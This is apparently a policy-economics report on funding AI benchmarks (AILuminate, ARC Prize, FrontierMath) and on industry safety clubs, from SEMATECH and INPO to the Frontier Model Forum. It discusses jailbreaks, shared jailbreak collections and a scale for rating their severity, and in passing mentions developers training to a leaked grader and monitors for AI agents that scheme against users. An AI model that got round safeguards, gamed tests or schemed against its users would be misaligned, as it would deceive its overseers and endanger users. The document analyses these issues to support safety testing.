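| Secure enclave | Legal work and code review | Any code the evaluator could not inspect; both sides must also trust the chip maker and the cloud company |

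### AILuminate

AILuminate measures how safely general-purpose chatbots respond to prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. It belongs to MLCommons, a non-profit that builds benchmarks with companies and universities. The safety test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each of its three languages, English, French and Chinese. A related test covers *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the official test needed, and MLCommons then divided them into the public and private sets.

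MLCommons offers access at four levels. Anyone starting out can use a small demonstration set. For regular work, developers can run the full practice set themselves and grade the answers with an open-source program. An online practice test uses the private grading program that MLCommons uses for its official results. Only MLCommons runs the official benchmark. Keeping the grader private is sensible, since a developer with a copy could train its model to score well on it.

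The free levels give a developer a lot of help finding and repairing faults. The gate mainly restricts access to the official result, which is useful for convincing customers. If the official result accounts for a quarter of AILuminate's value to a developer and the practice material accounts for the rest, excludability is 0.25, just above the 0.22 needed in the five-developer example. Excludability would fall below 0.22 if MLCommons tested the model anyway and published the score.

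A suite like this may not need large fees. Items in *VeriHarm-Bench*, made largely by AI models, cost $8.16 each. At that rate, 12,000 new prompts would cost about $98,000, or roughly $4,900 per test if spread over 20 official tests a year. Prompts from human writers would cost more, and the staff who maintain the grader would add to the total. MLCommons also looks for money outside official testing. Its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* has a section for sponsors and invites additional funding and contributions of work.

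### ARC Prize

ARC-AGI measures general reasoning rather than safety, but ARC Prize has published unusually detailed rules for running it as a hosted test. The benchmark's second version has a public set, a "semi-private" set and a private set, the last two with 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which pass through the developers' servers, and uses the private tasks to decide its competition.

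To detect leaks, it compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. Models have had more chance to train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. The check becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that solves nearly everything will show no gap whether or not the tasks have leaked.

ARC Prize doesn't charge developers for a place on its main leaderboard. It spends up to $10,000 on a run, accepts computing credits from developers and others, and chooses which models to test. A company that sells access to its model must have revenue of more than $10 million a month to qualify. This rule is meant to keep scores valid, because ARC Prize expects commercial pressure to keep a company of that size from tuning its model to one benchmark. It also excludes small companies that might have been willing to pay.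 Anyone can submit to a separate community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally verify those scores. ARC Prize also tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, so it turns down the frequent testing they might pay most for.

ARC Prize gets its money from individuals, foundations and AI developers, and spends much of it on prizes, for which it budgeted $2 million in 2026. Its testing policy promises that sponsors get no early access to hidden tasks and no special influence over the benchmarks. However, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, its undated appeal to donors, says that selected donors may join advisory groups and contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the testing policy, because advising on criteria is a form of influence even if donors never see the tasks.

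### FrontierMath

The AI developer OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns these problems and received all of them, with the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

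The contract also barred Epoch AI from revealing who was paying without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the benchmark's announcement in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its model o3. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a claim that they did not know of OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI accepts that many did not. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the complaint that started the dispute, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

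The economist Paul Romer thought the set of 50 was a poor safeguard. Because OpenAI would still own and see the questions, he objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the set did not test models on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. A company with the questions could, for instance, hire mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI later kept back both questions and solutions for part of Tier 4, an additional set of the hardest problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those it had. The numbers are too small to prove that access never helps, but they show no sign that it did in this case.

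Epoch AI chose a different arrangement for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Anyone can read the problems, which mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but Epoch AI sells access to the *verifiers*, programs that check whether a proposed solution works. In its announcement, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI promises to give all buyers the same access and not to grant any of them exclusive access. Buyers must report any success and share publication rights with Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

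The fee also makes sense because the benchmark is partly rivalrous. Epoch AI removes a problem once somebody solves it, so a successful user leaves fewer problems for the others. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the income helps cover the benchmark's cost, which is mainly mathematicians' pay.

Developers that don't pay can still get solutions checked. They can write their own verifiers for the simpler problems, and Epoch AI will try to check emailed solutions. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported that three people working with the model Claude had found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s whose defining property a short program can check. Anthropic had not bought access, and according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath*, OpenAI was still the only buyer in autumn 2026. The fee is probably worth paying only for a developer that wants to check many attempts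 automatically or to check solutions to problems with complicated verifiers.

### Errors in hidden items

Errors in secret test problems can go uncorrected for a long time. About a year and a half after FrontierMath was announced, an audit found errors in 42% of the problems in its original sets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals, and only twelve of the remaining problems are public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the revision raised scores for all models but left their ranking largely unchanged. The original scores therefore understated what models could do, which would be a serious fault in a test of dangerous abilities.

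An evaluator can let outsiders check the items without publishing them. If 42% of problems are faulty, a random sample of ten will include at least one faulty problem 99.6% of the time. A few independent mathematicians, bound to secrecy, could have reported errors early, provided that they checked closely enough to recognise them. Each problem would have taken them several hours or days, but this is still little work compared with writing 350 problems. Estimating the error rate would require a larger sample.

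AILuminate's public and hidden prompts come from the same suppliers. If MLCommons divided them at random, outsiders can estimate how many hidden prompts are faulty by examining the public ones. ARC Prize has a panel of three professors who review its scoring, security and publication rules. They don't review every result, so they provide less assurance about the tasks than a sample audit would.

### Advantages for a paying developer

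Under the FrontierMath contract, OpenAI could use the problems to see which methods worked, even if it never trained on them. Its rivals could not get the same material without OpenAI's consent. Contracts like this give a private advantage to the first developer to pay for a shared test.

An evaluator can offer all developers equal terms without losing money. Suppose access is worth $1 million to each of five developers, and each loses 10 cents for every dollar a rival gains. One of them would pay up to $1.4 million for exclusive access: $1 million for its own use and $0.4 million to keep the other four out. Selling to all five at $1 million each would raise $5 million. Under these assumptions, selling to every willing buyer raises more than an exclusive sale as long as a developer loses less than a dollar for each dollar a rival gains. Exclusive terms are more tempting before the work exists,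 when an evaluator has nothing to show and needs someone to fund it. A foundation's grant at that stage can keep the finished suite open to all developers on the same terms, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported Open Problems.

Disclosure is a weaker safeguard because it tells readers about an advantage without removing it. But it takes very little effort, and it matters to the experts who write the test items, some of whom may not want to work for a particular company. Epoch AI has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start. ARC Prize says it names all its donors and discloses in-kind support from developers.

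### Income from gating

Gating has mainly protected the validity of tests and has not clearly paid for any of these three. OpenAI funded most of the original FrontierMath, but it was buying ownership and answers rather than admission to a test that others could take on the same terms. The sale of verifiers, which has one known buyer, is the closest thing to an access fee that finances new test items. Unlike those two benchmarks, AILuminate is a safety suite, and MLCommons still seeks sponsors for it.

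Epoch AI has other income from companies. In *Work with our experts*, it offers to design benchmarks on commission. Its *Transparency* (2026) says that Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its mission, mainly public research. Even so, it relies primarily on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a general grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after one of $8.5 million in April 2025.

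Fees might work better for a safety suite whose scores customers or insurers demanded, because a developer could not get a trustworthy score by solving the items in-house, as Anthropic's researcher could with the Hadamard matrix. The evaluator would still need several buyers, because with only one it would depend on a company whose models it is supposed to judge.

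## How membership clubs worked in other industries

Developers could form a club, pay dues and decide together how much to spend, instead of waiting for an evaluator to find several buyers. Competing companies in other industries have done this for decades. American chipmakers researched manufacturing methods together, nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants, and banks warn one another about hackers. Economists have also worked out how pooling should change rivals' spending, mostly for research that lowers production costs.

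### What pooling changes among rivals

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) analyses two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. A unit of research lowers the firm's own cost per item by $1 and its rival's by the spillover, *σ* dollars. Each further unit of research costs more than the last.

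When one firm does research, its own output rises in proportion to 2 − *σ*, where *σ* is the spillover, and its rival's output changes in proportion to 2*σ* − 1. The rival gets some free knowledge but also faces a stronger competitor. Its output rises if the spillover is above one half and falls if it is below, because the stronger competition then reduces its output by more than the free knowledge raises it.

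A firm that chooses alone counts only the effect on itself, 2 − *σ*. Two firms that choose their research jointly, but still compete for customers, also count the effect on each other. The two effects add up to 1 + *σ*. Each firm's research is then

separate choice: *x* = *M*(2 − *σ*) / [*K* − (2 − *σ*)(1 + *σ*)]

joint choice: *x* = *M*(1 + *σ*) / [*K* − (1 + *σ*)<sup>2</sup>].

*M* is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost per item before research. *K* is larger when research is more expensive. The formulas differ only in that 1 + *σ* replaces 2 − *σ*, and the two are equal when *σ* is one half. With *M* at 100 and *K* at 9, they give these amounts:

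| Spillover | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 |

When little of a firm's research leaks to the other, firms do research partly to take each other's customers, and an agreement lets both stop. Each firm does too little research when much of it leaks, because it ignores what the other gains, and an agreement corrects this. Customers then benefit too, because the firms produce more. If the firms also agreed on production, they would do still more research but produce less than two fully independent firms. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected one result in a short note under the same title. The note finds that fully independent firms come closest to the amount of research that is best for society when the spillover is 0.4 or less.

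This is a problem for a club of AI developers because joint choice should raise spending the most on methods and test software, which a club can hardly withhold from nonmembers. Joint choice might even reduce spending on held-out items, which a club can withhold. A club could address this by using held-out items to attract dues and spending part of the dues on methods.

Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang studied in 1992 what happens if the firms also share all their results. As Flamm and Wang summarise it in *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), they found that sharing produces the most useful research if the firms also set their spending jointly, and the least if each firm sets its own. The formulas above give the same ranking at a spillover of 0.8, if full sharing means a spillover of 1. The table shows how far each firm's cost per item falls.

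| | Results leak at 0.8 | Results fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Each firm sets its own spending** | 31.6 | 28.6 |
| **The firms set spending jointly** | 56.3 | 80.0 |

Sharing without a funding commitment does worst because each firm can wait for the other's results and knows that its own will help a competitor. Developers that only promised to exchange test results might therefore test less. Kamien and Zang (1993) show in *Competing Research Joint Ventures* that splitting an industry into two competing ventures sometimes lowers prices more than a single venture would, but two clubs of AI developers would have to pay for two test suites.

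Safety testing differs from cost-cutting research. A firm that finds a cheaper process will use it, whereas a developer that finds a dangerous fault may have to delay a release or pay for a repair. Members can therefore fund tests jointly and then ignore the results. But because an accident at one developer may hurt the rest, developers that set spending jointly should spend more than they would separately, even when spillovers are somewhat below one half. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also count only the benefits to producers and customers, while much of the benefit of safety goes to other people. As Flamm and Wang point out, this kind of theory generally assumes that every firm joins, so it can't explain what makes firms join or stay.

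### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH in 1987, after Japanese producers had taken much of their market. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million. The Department of Defense matched these dues with up to $100 million a year, which covered just under half of a budget of about $200 million.

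The minimum and maximum dues favoured large companies. A firm with $50 million in sales would have paid 2% of its sales, while a firm with $3 billion would have paid only 0.5%. Executives at smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were employees of member companies, who stayed for 6 to 30 months. Several executives at member companies thought technology spread most easily through this personal contact.

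Equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and SEMATECH licensed its knowledge only to members for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly to the sales ban, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991, but members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. If a machine's value to a chipmaker halves every two years, a chipmaker that waits one year loses 29% of that value, and one that waits six to nine months loses 16% to 23%.

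Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership in SEMATECH lowered companies' research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. They compared 71 companies, six of them members, between 1970 and 1993, and allowed for each company's usual spending, its age and changes across the industry. A reduction of 1.4 points, applied to members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, comes to about $300 million a year. Members' average spending rose after SEMATECH opened, from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%, so the $300 million is an estimated reduction from what members would otherwise have spent.

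### Less duplication or less effort?

Irwin and Klenow think members mostly stopped duplicating one another's work. If fourteen companies would each have run the same $10 million experiment, running it once saves $130 million without losing any knowledge.

Their estimate gives a rough return on dues if this explanation is right and all the members are alike. Each dollar a member paid came with $13 from the other members and $14 from the government, so it gave access to $28 of research. A member that paid 1% of its sales in dues and whose total research spending still fell by 1.4% of sales must have cut its own research by 2.4% of sales. The $28 of shared research therefore replaced $2.40 of the member's own. Intel's figures are similar. By 1992 it believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million from contributing about $17 million a year, a return of $2.40 to $4.40 per dollar if it had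 contributed for four or five years.

If each dollar contributed returned $2.40 in value, joining was worthwhile only if a firm would have lost at least 42% of that value by staying out. Outsiders probably lost less than that from the delays alone, so members must have joined partly for joint products, such as their engineers' experience and influence over the research programme.

Lower spending could also mean that members put less effort into research, an objection Flamm and Wang raise to Irwin and Klenow. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that choose their research jointly reduce their research effort when spillovers are small. Productivity data might distinguish the two explanations, because productivity growth should slow if members reduced their effort but not if they only stopped duplicating research. However, Irwin and Klenow's productivity estimates were too imprecise to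 show which happened. They also found that membership raised profits, but profits should rise under either explanation, at least at first.

Sharing can even increase research. Suppose two companies must each spend $6 million on preliminary work and $2 million on a project of their own that would bring in $7 million. Neither will start, because each would spend $8 million to earn $7 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $5 million and both projects go ahead. Flamm and Wang use a similar example to show that shared and private research may be complements. If they are, a change in total spending is weak evidence of how much duplication there was.

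They also doubt the estimate itself. When they reran the analysis, they found that the published table had swapped two sets of results, and they could not reproduce most of the standard errors. Only 11 of the 71 companies were broad-based chipmakers like the six members. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data made the estimates less precise. They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced members' spending somewhat, but that the data can't show why. The $300 million a year figure is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

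The same ambiguity would arise if five developers replaced five similar $3 million test suites with one. Spending would fall by $12 million, but to judge whether safety had suffered, an outsider would need to know how many different dangers the developers tested for before and after. Some duplication is also useful, because a second team may notice errors the first missed.

### Departures and the end of the subsidy

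LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced processes to giving money to equipment companies. Spending on projects with equipment makers had risen from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. SEMATECH could keep the improved equipment from non-members only briefly, and it was relaxing those restrictions just as it spent more on equipment.

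Most members stayed. Government funding ended in 1996, and members then contributed more than before, according to Flamm and Wang. This is better evidence of SEMATECH's value than the spending estimates, because companies were paying the full cost. It also suggests that the return of $2.40 is too low. Without the government's money, the same calculation gives a return of only $1.20, and a company would have had little reason to stay unless exclusion was almost complete.

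Members who pay the full cost may want quick results. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. Test suites would fit that schedule, but research into which dangers to test for might take longer.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since then. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists 27 members and an operating budget of $81.6 million, mostly from dues based on the number of plant sites and reactors each member ran. That is about $0.8 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating.

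Members also lent INPO more than 600 employees in 2006 for short assignments, many of them on inspection teams. In *Statement for the Record*, Fertel (2009) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the nuclear industry that a team spends two weeks at each plant every two years. The team observes the staff, checks the equipment and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO also gives each plant an overall numerical rating. Once a year the industry's chief executives meet in private and openly discuss who is performing well and who is performing badly.

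INPO and its members keep the inspection reports confidential. This probably makes employees more candid, and it lets a company admit a fault without alarming its customers. But confidentiality also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is strict enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, has its own inspectors, and INPO encourages plants to let the commission read INPO's reports.

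One outsider, the industry's collective insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), routinely reads INPO's reports, which it may study at INPO's office. Fertel says that NEIL uses INPO's assessments in setting each company's insurance rating. ANI, which reinsures part of NEIL's business, says that part covers the entire American commercial nuclear fleet. If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO can complain to the member's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and finally suspend the member, which it has never had to do. INPO says a suspension would limit the company's ability to get insurance.

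The law gives reactor owners another reason to care about one another's safety. If a serious accident at one reactor used up the first layer of liability insurance, the owners of all other reactors had to contribute up to $100.6 million per reactor. An owner of four reactors could have lost $402 million through somebody else's mistake. But avoiding this charge probably isn't enough on its own to justify the dues. To save an owner $0.8 million per reactor a year on average, INPO would have to lower the annual chance of such an accident by almost 0.8 percentage points, which is probably more than the total chance of one.

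The ordinary benefits of a well-run plant are much larger. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the extra output is about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year. At $40 per megawatt-hour, INPO would need to have caused only 1% of the increase to cover the reactor's dues.

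It is uncertain how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined, so there were no non-members to compare with, and the regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Companies also hired more operators and put a training simulator at every site. But dues are so small compared with the gains that even sceptical members would have had reason to stay.

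New companies are less convinced. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Most of the companies now exploring reactors have never built one, so they have not seen INPO's help make a plant run better. Some told Camacho they might join later. Insurers may push them to, because insurers refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. In the meantime, an accident at a new company could damage the whole industry.

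The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most encouraging precedent for a safety club, but its members had two advantages over AI developers. The work that made a reactor safer often also made it more productive. Power companies also compete only in certain areas, so most of them lose little when another company's plant improves.

### FS-ISAC

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), founded in 1999, circulates warnings about hackers and advice on stopping them. *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (FS-ISAC, 2023) puts its members' combined assets at $100 trillion. FS-ISAC sets dues by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, using measures such as assets, revenue and the number of customers for whom the firm clears payments or trades. Members in higher tiers also get more. In FS-ISAC's 2025 chart, which has seven tiers, the allowance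 for its sharing tool falls from 100 in tier 1 to 4 in tier 6. Only the top four tiers can attend the monthly meeting for heads of security.

Similar centres in other industries publish their prices. *Become a Member*, from RH-ISAC, the centre for retailers and hotels, lists fees from $550 a year for companies with revenue below $100 million to $44,000 for those above $20 billion. Health-ISAC charges between $2,400 and $95,000 and gives every tier the same benefits. Compared with SEMATECH's minimum of $1 million, these fees would keep out very few companies, but they still take a larger share of revenue from small ones. As a share of revenue, a retailer with $100 million pays about eight times as much as one with $20 billion.

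Firms that stay out of FS-ISAC miss the alerts, the automatic data feeds and the members' discussions. Basic membership was once free, according to CU Times' *FS-ISAC a good deal for financial services security* (2004), a report for credit unions. Government agencies and regulators had no access to the system, which presumably made members less afraid to report their own failures.

Dues pay for the staff and software, but much of the useful information comes from members, and a bank can pay its dues and report nothing. Suppose that reporting an attack costs a bank $50,000 in staff time and risk to its reputation, and that the warning is worth $5,000 to each of 100 other members. If the bank reported the attack, the group would gain $450,000 overall, but the bank would lose $50,000. It will not report unless a rule requires it to, it owes a favour, or it gains some private benefit. Excluding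 non-payers does not solve this problem, because the bank has paid its dues.

The Asian Banker's *Supply Chain and Ransomware Threats Drove 60% Increase in Global Cyber Intelligence* reports a 60% rise in intelligence sharing through FS-ISAC and attributes it to new threats. A larger volume of messages doesn't show whether most members contributed or only a few large banks did, or whether the warnings prevented any losses.

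Economists disagree about whether sharing security information raises or lowers members' own spending on security. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon and colleagues focused on costs and warned that firms might free ride on one another's information and invest too little. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added the effect on customers. In their model, two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to disclose about their breaches, and then set prices. Disclosure helps the other firm avoid a faulty product, such as an unreliable firewall, but the information can also leak and damage the reputation of the firm that reported it.

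Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing and investment reinforce each other, and that when one firm does more of either, the other has reason to do more too. Better security makes customers more confident in the whole industry, which raises demand and weakens price competition. Sharing benefits firms more when they are large or when they compete closely by selling similar products. The result is weaker if security costs grow with sales. Firms also share less than is best for society, so a government would have to offer them extra incentives to reach the best amount.

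The result depends on customers noticing and rewarding better security. A bank's customers may do so after a well-publicised theft. AI developers' customers have shown little sign of doing so, since developers rarely publicise what they did about outside findings. If customers don't respond, the warning about free riding is more likely to apply.

Leaks can also end cooperation. Gal-Or and Ghose write that Next Generation Software Services, a security company, cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003. It accused CERT of passing the company's reports of software flaws to possible competitors.

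### Which conditions recurred

All three clubs gave paying members a private benefit that outsiders could not easily get. SEMATECH members got trained engineers and early access to equipment, INPO members' plants ran better, and FS-ISAC members got timely warnings. For SEMATECH and INPO, the benefit was probably large compared with the dues. Neither club had to rely on members' concern for the industry as a whole.

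SEMATECH (14 members) and INPO (27) were also small, and required each member to contribute a set amount of money. In a group of that size, members can see who is not doing their share, and INPO's annual meeting ensures that they see it. FS-ISAC is much larger and charges according to a firm's size and risk, but it depends on what each firm chooses to report. It comes closest to the arrangement that did worst in the theory, in which firms share results without agreeing how much to contribute.

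Of the three clubs, only INPO had a strong outside penalty for leaving, and it alone has included every operator in its industry from the start. SEMATECH had a reward instead, the government's matching money, but lost three members while that money was still coming in. It survived after the subsidy ended, so a club can last without an outside penalty if membership is valuable enough. But a company can leave such a club when membership becomes inconvenient, and the one most likely to leave may be the one whose safety most worries the others. INPO could threaten such a company because the company would still have needed insurance. Clubs among AI developers would need similar leverage over their members, perhaps through mutual insurance.

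## Membership clubs among AI developers

Six American developers belong to a club called the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum lacks the leverage over its members that insurance gave the nuclear industry's club. A company that left would lose its board seat and the forum's early warnings, but it could go on selling models as before.

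### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that identifies good safety practice, supports research and passes safety information between developers. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. It does not lobby.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* (2024) requires more of applicants than a fee. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models endanger public safety, disclose how it evaluates and reduces the risks, and support outside evaluations. Its internal safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and contribute money for at least three years, so a company cannot join for one year's findings and then leave.

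A developer several months behind the leaders can meet the Forum's technical requirement, because the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The safety conditions are a bigger obstacle, and they exclude the developers that most need help. A company with no safety review gets none of the warnings members receive, and its users bear the risk. But the conditions give applicants a reason to improve, which a fee does not, and they make membership valuable as a credential.

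The sums involved are small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If the six members paid equal shares of the larger figure, each paid $500,000. Programmes took 55% to 61% of spending, or less than $2 million a year, and administration took 35% to 42%. The Stanford group's grant for cybersecurity benchmarks was larger than the Forum's annual spending on programmes, and the nuclear operators' institute had a budget about 27 times the Forum's.

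The Forum's survival at this price is weak evidence on whether exclusion can finance test suites. Even a developer that would lose only 6% of the value of shared findings by staying out would gain from paying $500,000 if the findings were worth more than about $8.3 million a year to it. Companies of this size might also pay that much for the credential alone.

### What members tell one another

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks specific to frontier models. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of this information. Members differ in what they risk by reporting under each category, and the last column of the table is a judgement of those risks.

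| Category | Examples | What a member may lose by reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | Rivals learn where its safeguards fail |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, signs of an attack | Little, apart from admitting that somebody tried to break in |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting autonomously | Rivals learn what its newest model can do |

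The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, each limited to safety or security: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

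Limiting how members can use shared reports reduces what a member loses by helping a rival. If a rival could use a report only to block an attack, the member that filed it would give away no advantage in selling models. But the limit is hard to police. Safe development includes making synthetic training data to close known safety gaps, and a team that studies how a rival's model plans a cyberattack will also learn something about making its own model better at planning. The reporting member would have trouble proving that a rival had used its report this way, so it will probably share jailbreaks more readily than its most revealing results about capabilities, which it will probably hold back.

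The Forum's limited descriptions of the exchange fit that guess. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to produce guidance and evaluation datasets on *dual-use prompts*, requests in biology or cybersecurity that could help a defender or an attacker. The May brief adds that the shared information led to concrete improvements across member firms.

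Neither account includes the number of reports, the names of the members that filed them or an example of a repair. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how busy the exchange is or whether two companies do most of the reporting. They also cannot tell which repairs members would have made without the exchange, since each member has its own red team. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing a jailbreak helps attackers. But the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish the number of reports in each category, the number of members that filed at least one, and the median time from report to repair. It could also let an independent reader see the reports, as the nuclear operators' institute does with its insurer.

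Dues do not ensure that members share information. In the banks' sharing centre, a firm can pay its fee and still not report attacks, and the Forum's agreement is also voluntary. The Forum has only six members, so the others should notice if one reports nothing, which should help. But they cannot check whether that company is withholding findings or looked and found nothing.

Members also worry about who else may learn of a report. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if a voluntary exchange exposes them to regulatory reporting duties, and that voluntary exchanges work better than mandatory reporting for near misses. This argument is reasonable for a jailbreak caught in testing, but it also serves the members' interests, and it doesn't justify keeping a serious incident from a regulator.

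The Forum plans to test sharing with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring exchanges with governments. If outsiders received everything free, membership would lose part of its value, but the Forum would lose little money at current fees. The reports it gained might be worth more than the lost fees. Members' own staff produce most of the findings, so a newcomer that reports what it finds contributes what the exchange mainly depends on. Sharing with a developer that only receives reports would be harder to justify on that basis, although the developer's users would be safer.

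### What the Forum keeps and what it publishes

The four founders promised a public library of solutions when they announced the Forum in 2023, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. By February 2026, the Forum was also planning materials too sensitive to release publicly. It now generally shares work with the public if it contains no dangerous details and limits the rest to members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as biological risk thresholds, security for AI agents and testing in several languages. These mostly concern methods, which a club would find hard to withhold. Jailbreak collections and some of the evaluation datasets stay private. A March 2025 brief proposed making some biological test results public, sharing others only with trusted experts, and restricting the rest to the developer.

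The clearest example of a method worth giving away is the scale in Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It scores a hacking-related jailbreak on four things:

- how much ability it adds for the attacker
- how wide a range of abilities it unlocks
- how easily someone can use it
- how easily someone can discover it

A one-sentence prompt would rate high on all four if it made a model write working attacks on many kinds of system and amateurs could stumble on it, while a trick that takes an expert a week and yields textbook material would rate low. A security team can use the scores to decide which weakness to repair first.

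Members get most of the benefit of this scale from publishing it, because outside researchers who report jailbreaks can then use it too. The developers get reports they can compare and spend less time arguing over severity. Five of the six members supplied statements of support with the first version. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to test the scale's most important requirement, that different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

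For benchmarks, Esposito and Zhang also recommend keeping test material private while publishing methods. The Forum seems to have a different motive, though. It withholds a dataset mainly because the dataset could help someone build a weapon, and whether a safety team has paid doesn't affect how dangerous it would be to share the dataset with that team. The safety concern therefore justifies vetting recipients but does not by itself justify charging them. To raise money from its datasets, the Forum would have to turn away some non-members that it had no security reason to refuse.

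### The AI Safety Fund

The founders made their largest joint payment for evaluations through a separate grant fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes an initiative of more than $10 million that began in October 2023, supported by the four founding companies, three foundations and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. The annual report gives the amount as $12 million. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not among the named supporters.

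The AI Safety Fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients in 2024. Its second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The second-round projects included monitors to detect AI agents scheming against their users, automated red-teaming for biological risks, and tests of whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Grants averaged about $400,000 across the two rounds.

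It is unclear how much money the fund has left. If it raised $12 million, at most $2.8 million remains after the two rounds, minus running costs. But the Forum's executive director writes that the fund has allocated more than $10 million, so the balance may be less than $2 million. The Meridian Institute, which first ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, and it mentions no plan to raise more.

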